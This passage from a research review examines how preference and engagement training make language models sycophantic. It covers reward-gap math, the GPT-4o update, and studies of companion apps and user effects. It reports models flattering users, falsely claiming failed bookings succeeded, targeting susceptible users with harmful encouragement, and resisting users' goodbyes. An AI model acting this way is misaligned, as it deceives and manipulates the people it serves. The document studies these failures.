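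With the same rewards and pressure, a base policy that agrees only 1% of the time agrees about 2.7% of the time after training. The odds of agreement become 2.72 times as high in both cases, but a model that almost always corrected the user still does. If the rewards are swapped, so that correction earns 1 and agreement 0.5, the same pressure lowers the agreement rate of the model that began at 20% to about 8%.

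Real replies have many different scores, so the researchers prove a more general result. The change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

where *A* is 1 for a reply that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance, taken over the base policy's replies, is positive if agreeing replies have higher weights on average than the others. Agreement increases exactly when this is so. Biologists describe natural selection with an equation of the same form.

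For a yes-or-no property like *A*, the change also equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*, where *p* is the original rate of agreement and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 2.72)/3.65, or about 20 percentage points. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. A model that nearly always gives the same answer about a fact, whatever the user believes, therefore changes little even when the reward model favours agreement.

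When the pressure is weak, agreement with the false claim rises if its average reward is higher than that of correction, and falls if it is lower. Under strong pressure, a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5% get 10. Corrections average 0.5, so weak pressure increases agreement. Strong pressure almost eliminates agreement, because it gives the corrections that score 10 far more weight than any other reply.

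Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula but uses a reply's rank instead of the size of its reward. If the model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing reply outscores every correction, the best of four replies is a correction only if all four are. Agreement rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, whether the difference in reward is 0.5 or 0.005. In reinforcement learning, a difference of 0.005 would have almost no effect at moderate pressure. This sensitivity to rank may be one reason the two methods can give different results with the same reward model.

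### How comparisons create a reward gap

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds that a rater picks the first over the second. If 62% of raters choose agreement over correction, the difference is about 0.5, the same as in the worked example. So a modest preference for agreement among raters can double the rate of agreement from 20% to 40% if the pressure is high enough.

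Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one matter directly. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, then average these over the replies that the base policy would give. This average equals the reward gap if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly and there are enough comparisons. A positive average therefore means that weak optimisation increases agreement.

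A bias towards agreement favours whatever the user believes rather than one side of a dispute. Raters might approve of agreement with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next, so balancing the political views in the prompts would not remove the bias.

The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies are tactful, and raters choose each of them over a correction 60% of the time. The rest are so crude that raters choose them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But if corrections score 0, the tactful replies score about 0.41 and the crude ones about −4.6, so the average for agreement is −0.09 because the few crude replies score so far below zero.

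Weak pressure would slightly reduce agreement in this case. But as the pressure grows, the crude replies soon disappear, while the tactful ones still score higher than corrections. With β at 1, agreement would rise from 20% to about 25%. A developer therefore needs to know both how often agreement wins and how strongly raters prefer some replies to others to predict the effect of training.

Raters' choices may also be too inconsistent to fit any single set of scores. Some raters might choose reply A over B and B over C, while others choose C over A. The reward model can then only approximate their choices, and its errors could make the gap negative even when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement. The researchers show that the gap is still positive whenever the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error.

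### Testing the prediction

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and reinforcement learning that finds the exact optimum. Real systems meet none of these conditions. A model can also learn to produce replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes, earning high scores that no rater would endorse. The best-of-N formula depends less on these assumptions because it describes the selection itself, which involves no training.

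Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using factual questions from the test set that Sharma's team published. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

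Agreement with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer.

The researchers then tried best-of-N selection on replies from a different model. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap, as predicted. Some success was to be expected, since the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the replies, but the test shows that a gap measured on one model's replies can predict how selection affects another's.

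The study does not show that the raters' preference for agreement caused the gaps. The agreeing replies came from a model told to support the user, so they may also have sounded more encouraging or more confident. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, and they acknowledge that style could explain part of the gap. One of their sample prompts also contains no real misconception, since it only asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

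They also compared a published model trained with reinforcement learning to the same model before that training, and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. This fits the theory, but one pair of models cannot show that a reward gap was the cause.

Training the same model under different graders makes the effect of the reward easier to isolate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded it anyway. For example, the AI grader for social harmony was to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of Llama with rules favouring the value and another with rules favouring its opposite.

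After 1,000 training steps, the copy whose rules favoured the value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% for the other copy. The difference had grown from only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. However, the team had deliberately chosen values likely to favour sycophancy. When they picked another 20 at random, the differences went in both directions.

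This is good evidence that a reward can increase sycophancy, because the two copies in each pair differed only in their grading rules. Even with rules that favoured the opposite value, the model agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time, which suggests that a thousand steps with a different reward removed little of the sycophancy. Longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

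### Penalising agreement

If the reward gap is the problem, a developer could subtract something from the reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that prevents training from making the model agree with false claims more often than it did before. It is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example, *m*₁ is *e*² and *m*₀ is *e*¹, so the penalty is 0.5. This lowers the reward for agreement from 1 to 0.5, the same as for correction, and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, the penalty is zero. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training, so the model keeps as much as possible of what it learns from raters about other qualities.

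The penalty doesn't remove the original 20%. To apply it, a developer must detect both that the user's claim is false and that the reply endorses it. Endorsement can be hard to detect, since a reply can support a claim through what it leaves out. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may produce replies that exploit them. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, the researchers suggest a single penalty for all false claims, which prevents an increase only on average.

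They did not test the penalty themselves but cite an earlier experiment with a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted the classifier's score from the reward.

To test this, they had a model comment on 300 poems, with the user saying they liked the poem, saying they disliked it, or giving no opinion. A non-sycophantic critic would be equally positive in all three cases. As N rose towards 32, the user's opinion affected the comments more with the ordinary reward and less with the penalty.

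The result shows that a penalty can reverse the direction of selection, at least for feedback on poems. Because best-of-N only selects among replies, we can't conclude that the model would learn to give more honest feedback. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that classifiers of this kind can be brittle, and they left the question of whether the penalty makes replies worse to future research. Their penalty also applied to sycophancy in general, whereas the theoretical penalty applies only when the user has a false belief.

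### Rating answers to one's own questions

Another approach is to use different raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose agreement over truth because agreeing seems kinder or because they share the user's belief.

Shared beliefs should matter most when the rater is the user. People who write a question containing a misconception presumably believe it, whereas an independent rater may not. The researchers therefore conjecture that preference training makes models more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when someone else rates the answers.

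Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but the preference datasets offer some weak evidence. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users of the site, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers picked replies as if they had written the requests. When the user's moral claim was invalid, the tilt towards agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, which fits the conjecture. Over all claims, however, the tilt was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison is inconclusive.

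A better test would show the same pairs of replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then train a reward model on each group's choices. If the prompt writers' reward model had a larger gap on false claims, developers would have a reason to use independent raters. Independent raters would not solve the whole problem, because those in the misconceptions experiment also chose some sycophantic replies. The conjecture also matters for training on live users' reactions, because those users are judging answers to their own questions.

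### Is sycophancy unavoidable?

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of preference training and "not a fixable bug." In this view, a rater weighs accuracy, tone, detail and much else, in a mixture that should change with the context, but a choice between two replies records only one bit of information. Because agreement tends to accompany perceived quality, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and no amount of extra data can correct this. Quan Cheng recommends asking people what is wrong with a reply instead, because a factual error or a contradiction can be checked on its own.

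This argument is partly right. If raters favour agreement on some kind of prompt, collecting more choices from the same raters will only measure their bias more accurately. The mathematical results support this, since in them a reward model with unlimited data still learns the bias.

But preference training does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. In the experiment with three public reward models, corrections had a higher average score than agreement on most prompts, and stronger selection on those prompts reduced agreement. Sharma's team had already found that two kinds of sycophancy fell under best-of-N selection. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to compare three open models before and after preference training, and sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons. These results would be hard to explain if pairwise choice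 itself were the problem.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and one piece of evidence it cites is doubtful. It credits the Anthropic study with showing that training based largely on written prohibitions made Claude less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. In that study, however, GPT-4 was the most resistant to a user's wrong suggestions. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, compared with 42% for GPT-4.

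Asking raters what is wrong with a reply might not avoid the bias either. A rater who believes that muscle turns into fat would mark the correct answer as an error. Fact-checking tools would help, but a developer can also give them to raters who choose between two replies.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that preference training may increase sycophancy on some prompts even while reducing it on others. Across millions of varied prompts, some will probably have a positive gap. We can't infer from the 30–40% figure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose prompts that put pressure on the model and used reward models much smaller than many commercial ones. The overall effect also depends on how common such prompts are and how often the base policy already agrees.

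### Approval and benefit

Raters' approval can therefore explain why sycophancy increases in training, when it does. This explains sycophancy by one of its consequences, the approval it receives, which need not benefit anyone.

A rater approves of a reply before anyone has acted on it. The approved reply may well be good for a user who is right or needs reassurance. If the user is wrong about muscle and fat, the comforting reply leaves them misinformed, but the rater's approval has the same effect on training. Even people who rate answers to their own questions may approve of one that harms them.

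The approval can also come from an AI grader, as it did in the Llama experiment, whether or not any human would have liked the replies.

If customers want the same replies that raters choose, the developer may earn more revenue, but that revenue plays no part in this loop. Training would increase sycophancy just as much if customers disliked it, as long as raters kept choosing it and the developer did not intervene.

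## Training on users' reactions and on engagement

When a developer trains on users' reactions, approval comes from the person who asked the question and may act on the answer, whereas a paid rater who approves a comforting answer about muscle and fat has nothing at stake. Williams, Carroll and colleagues note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that developers get users' clicks, further messages and return visits for free. Developers can keep collecting these for as long as people use the product.

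Users know their own situation better than raters do, and they live with the results of a chatbot's advice. But most of them react within seconds, before they see those results. If someone clicks thumbs up when a chatbot encourages them to leave a job, and finds out months later that leaving was a mistake, the training data will contain only the thumbs up.

The model also has more information about a user than about a rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so training can only favour replies that please raters on average. A user's messages reveal opinions, moods and weaknesses, so training on that user's ratings can teach the model to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of person.

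A rating records a user's judgment of a reply, but a user may continue a conversation either because the reply was delightful or because it left something out. Someone who asks for the capital of France, reads "Paris" and leaves has got what they wanted, but a reward for continued conversation would count that reply as a failure and score a teaser higher. Ratings seem more likely to encourage sycophancy, and a reward for continuation more likely to encourage engagement-seeking.

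### Rewarding, choosing and monitoring

The effect of any such signal depends on how the developer uses it. As a training reward, it changes the model's parameters with each batch of replies. The developer can also use it to choose between finished versions of the model, often through an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Or the developer may only monitor it.

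*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model, all developed with engagement as the goal. The model runs the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are separate from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained mainly on those rankings supplied the main reward.

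The team also trained models to predict what real users would do after a reply, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes. User data was too noisy to serve as the main reward. The team ultimately kept only the predictions of continued conversation and of a thumbs-up, which it used to select replies for further training. A seven-day A/B test compared each new version with a baseline. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on the measure of depth.

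This is good evidence that a large developer has trained a model for engagement. It is weaker evidence that the training produced engagement-seeking, because the characters also improved in other ways, and people may have stayed longer because the characters were more enjoyable to talk to. For instance, the characters followed instructions 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%, and Nie and colleagues say that generating images during chats contributed significantly to engagement.

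Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, is a smaller example. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), its developers optimise the predicted probability that a user will return, together with signals of the user's welfare that are meant to limit how the model can raise that probability. In therapy, a return visit can mean that the help is working or that it isn't, so the training's effect on users depends heavily on how good the welfare signals are.

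### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a general assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the update as an adjustment to the model's default personality and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

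The reward combined the clicks with other signals, such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check and that the changes together weakened that signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The effects of such changes can add up. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim originally earns 0.5 less than correcting it, and that each of two changes raises the reward for agreement by 0.3. Either change alone leaves correction ahead by 0.2, but both together put agreement ahead by 0.1.

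The checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline tests, which score a model's answers without involving users, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

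The company monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' approval therefore influenced the model in two ways, through the clicks that changed its parameters and through the trial that persuaded managers to release it. The trial's role is better documented, since OpenAI says outright that users' positive signals decided the release. The managers apparently knew that people liked the new version but not that flattery was part of the reason, and they withdrew it when they found out.

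The accounts don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Comparing the model before and after the update shows only the combined effect of all the changes, and OpenAI writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Testing versions with one change each for sycophancy would have helped to separate the causes, but neither account reports such a test.

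The accounts also don't describe OpenAI training the model to keep people talking. The longer one mentions usage patterns only as something the company looks at in A/B tests. The episode is evidence about training on approval and is less closely connected with engagement. To fix the problem, OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is still a user signal, though a slower one.

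### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had already shown the effects of training on ratings alone in 2024, in a much simpler setting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

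The conversations lasted one or two turns and came from four settings. In one, people told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the dangers of things that users were unsure about trying. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

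Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending theft. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received descriptions suggesting that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target the susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

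The other 98% of users gave the susceptible ones little protection because a model that can tell two groups apart earns the highest total reward by giving each group what that group rewards. A single model treated the two groups differently, in line with what each rewarded, which is also good evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour.

Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them. Standard sycophancy benchmarks often showed no change, perhaps because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

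The biggest limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the one about unsure users is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does with such feedback, but not how many ChatGPT users click thumbs up on advice that harms them. The model was also rewarded for approval rather than for continued conversation, and training became unstable when the team tried longer conversations of up to ten steps.

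### Rewarding a companion for longer chats

Chai, a companion app with millions of users, has tested a reward for engagement itself on its users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J 6B, an early open model that they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They generated four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted reward (best-of-N selection), so the chatbot's parameters stayed the same.

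The reward model was trained on earlier users' behavior. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than regenerate it, and a third combined the two. The team gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model. Conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a session, and retention is the share of users still active on day 30.

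| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error for retention is about 4.5 percentage points. According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. However, in the test where retention rose by 30%, conversations were only about 17% longer. Of the three rewards, the one that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest users. People seem to come back for somewhat different reasons than they continue a conversation, so a company that aims for return visits may get a different chatbot from one that aims for long sessions.

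Earlier users' behaviour determined which replies later users saw, so there was a feedback loop. It is less clear what the loop favoured, because Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the chosen replies were more flattering or clingier. GPT-J is a weak model, so the reward model could have raised engagement a lot just by rejecting dull or incoherent replies. Engagement also depended on things other than content, since an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The paper is rather unfinished, with an "X" in place of several numbers.

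### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

The goodbye study by De Freitas and colleagues looks at behaviour that is clearly about engagement. Among the five apps that produced manipulative replies, the rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

Another experiment tested whether such replies keep people in the chat. After a 15-minute conversation with a companion built on GPT-4, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. All five kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. On average, participants stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after the neutral reply, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

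Enjoyment did not explain the difference. The teaser worked largely through curiosity, while some of the extra messages after other tactics came from annoyance. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in these 75.4% of users repeated that they were leaving. Training that rewards continued conversation would also reward getting replies such as "You can't stop me."

So such a reward would favour these replies, but we don't know whether any reward did. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may cling to the user because of its description. If an app promotes the characters that keep people talking longest, clinging could also spread without any change to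 the model.

The comparison between apps doesn't settle the question either. Flourish, the wellness app in the study, didn't use these tactics, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show that commercial motives explain the gap. Chai, whose developers had published their experiments with engagement rewards two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five manipulative apps. Its model had probably changed since then, but if rewarding engagement reliably produced manipulative goodbyes, you would not expect Chai to have the lowest rate.

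Companion apps also prolong conversations in less dramatic ways. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that ended every turn with a question. One man told his companion that he felt down, and after he had talked about it and felt better, it asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief". Another user's companion asked him in the evening how his day at school had gone. Some people download these apps for this kind of attention, so it is hard to say when the attention exceeds what the user came for.

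Chat logs suggest which behaviors a reward for continuing the conversation might reinforce. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had written them. They lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are only correlations, but a reward model trained to predict continuation learns from correlations, so it could score romantic replies highly even if they don't make conversations longer.

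### General assistants in 2026

Tests of general assistants also find engagement-seeking, though in milder forms. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares how models and people respond as someone discloses more or less about themselves. In one pattern of disclosure, models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash showed more retention and engagement behaviour than people. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was about a third of the gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

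Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on EUDAIMONIA and found that they broke the rule against engagement hooks less often than the rules about disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, offering a replacement for human relationships, and flattery. They broke the flattery rule in 54% of checks. Failure rates on EUDAIMONIA are much higher than one would expect in everyday use, because the researchers kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

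Within 19 months, xAI's Grok models went from the highest overall violation rate, 67.3%, to the lowest. The company presumably wanted people to keep using Grok throughout, so a commercial interest in engagement can't by itself explain how its models behave. Something in their training or instructions must have changed.

Both studies measure what models write, so they don't show what causes the behaviour. An assistant might end its answers with a question because training rewarded it, because it was following a system prompt, or because helpful people in its training text do the same. The test that found no teasers in GPT-5 models without a system prompt is more informative about causes, because it excluded one of these possible influences.

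### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it describes as one of the ways it teaches its models to apply its written principles. Its public statements about engagement are less specific. It has said that it watches return visits rather than time spent, and it lists "usage patterns" among the results it considers in A/B tests. These statements don't reveal which patterns count, how much weight they get relative to other results, or whether any of them also serve as a reward in training.

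A company can truthfully say that it does not optimise for time spent and still choose, several times a year, the version that brings the most people back. In Chai's experiment, a reward model that barely lengthened conversations raised retention by a quarter.

The published evidence of training for engagement comes from products whose purpose is conversation. Nie and colleagues contrast social characters with assistants, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful, and their paper does not describe how Meta trains its assistant. The goodbye study, which covers PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.ai, shows that most of the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers have a motive to prolong use. Outsiders could tell whether this motive shaped the replies only if the makers disclosed what they reward in training, what they write in their prompts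 and how they choose between versions.

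## Do users and developers benefit?

Only developers know how much money flattery earns them, but outside researchers can test whether users like it, come back for it and benefit from it. Flattery can have one of these effects without the others. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her brother off a guest list, and it tells her that she did nothing wrong. She may be pleased with the answer today and think less of it next month. Even if she never changes her mind, she may have lost a good relationship with her brother because of it. The developer's income depends on whether she is pleased and comes back, and hardly at all on how she gets on with her brother.

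### How often models take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues examined how often models approve of what users do and how this affects people. They first ran 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of prompts.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models approved of the user's conduct in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position. Human advisers, who were professional columnists or Reddit users with highly rated answers, approved in 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models disagreed 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about lying, breaking the law and other harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto university paperwork, the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a position.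 Rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's.

The article summarises these results as AI affirming users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 appears to be in percentage points. On the advice questions, the models approved more than twice as often as humans, a difference of 48 points. The main text doesn't explain the 49, but it matches the average difference across the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). That calculation would treat the human approval rate for statements about harmful conduct as zero, although the study doesn't report one.

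The size of the gap also depends on which replies are counted. Most replies, from both models and people, neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, and the researchers left these out because human annotators couldn't classify them reliably. Cheng and colleagues' preprint gives the full counts. Of all replies to the advice questions, about 25% of the models' and 12% of people's explicitly approved. The models still approved about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points.

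On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. A model that disagreed with the community for a good reason would still count as sycophantic. The researchers report that the result also held when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead.

### Approval compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit. One dispute was about an expectant parent who announced the pregnancy at Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers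 had instructed to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after approval than after disapproval. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. The figures for imagined disputes are for replies in a neutral tone.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
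|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who received approving replies from the model were 25% more convinced they had been right than people who received disapproving ones. They were also 10% less willing to make amends and 13% more inclined to use the model again. Participants with imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after approving ones.

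These are large effects for a single conversation, but they come from comparing approval with disapproval. The study has no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So it can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more convinced and how much came from disapproval making them less convinced.

It is also unclear whether the approving model gave worse advice in the live chat. The researchers deliberately asked about conflicts in which either side might have a case. The disapproving model had instructions to find fault with the user regardless, though some users presumably had nothing to apologise for.

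*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation. Those who talked to the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral model, and they were no less able to see the other side. Blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict the *Science* results, but it suggests that disapproval accounts for some of the difference there.

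### The same content in a different tone

One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there", while keeping the content the same. The friendlier tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Developers therefore probably can't reduce the influence of an assistant's approval by making it sound more formal.

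Tone may matter more for whether people come back. In the preprint, approval raised the intention to return by 0.83 points when the tone was neutral but by only about 0.26 when it was friendly. The difference was only just significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. If the difference is real, a developer could have an assistant correct people in a friendly way and lose little of their goodwill.

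In the other experiment with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its approval affected their judgment just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them.

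### What people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, then asked which one they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

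In another of their experiments, participants rated the sycophantic version significantly higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for information. Feeling understood benefits the user, at least while the conversation lasts. People may value it for its own sake, as they value a sympathetic friend who has no useful advice.

It is less clear that people would choose flattery if they knew they were getting it. In the live chat in *Science*, 7% of participants who had talked to the approving model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change if users could see the sycophancy, since people lose trust in a friend when they find out the friend's praise is insincere. Neither team tested this by telling people about the flattery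 before asking them to choose.

### After several weeks of use

To test whether a preference formed after one conversation fades with use, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI at all, for three weeks. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems, most of which involved a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

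Throughout the trial, participants who used the sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice than those who used the neutral model. Users of the sycophantic model also felt increasingly understood, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

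They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they did not spend significantly less time with other people, and the groups did not differ significantly in emotional wellbeing, intellectual humility or how well they felt other people understood them. The trial found small harms and no lasting benefit, though three weeks may be too short for either to develop fully.

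A second trial found that liking and attachment can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied AI that seeks a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences. This behaviour differs from sycophancy, though the two can occur together. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the resulting versions every weekday for four weeks.

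In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Yet participants who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than the other participants'.

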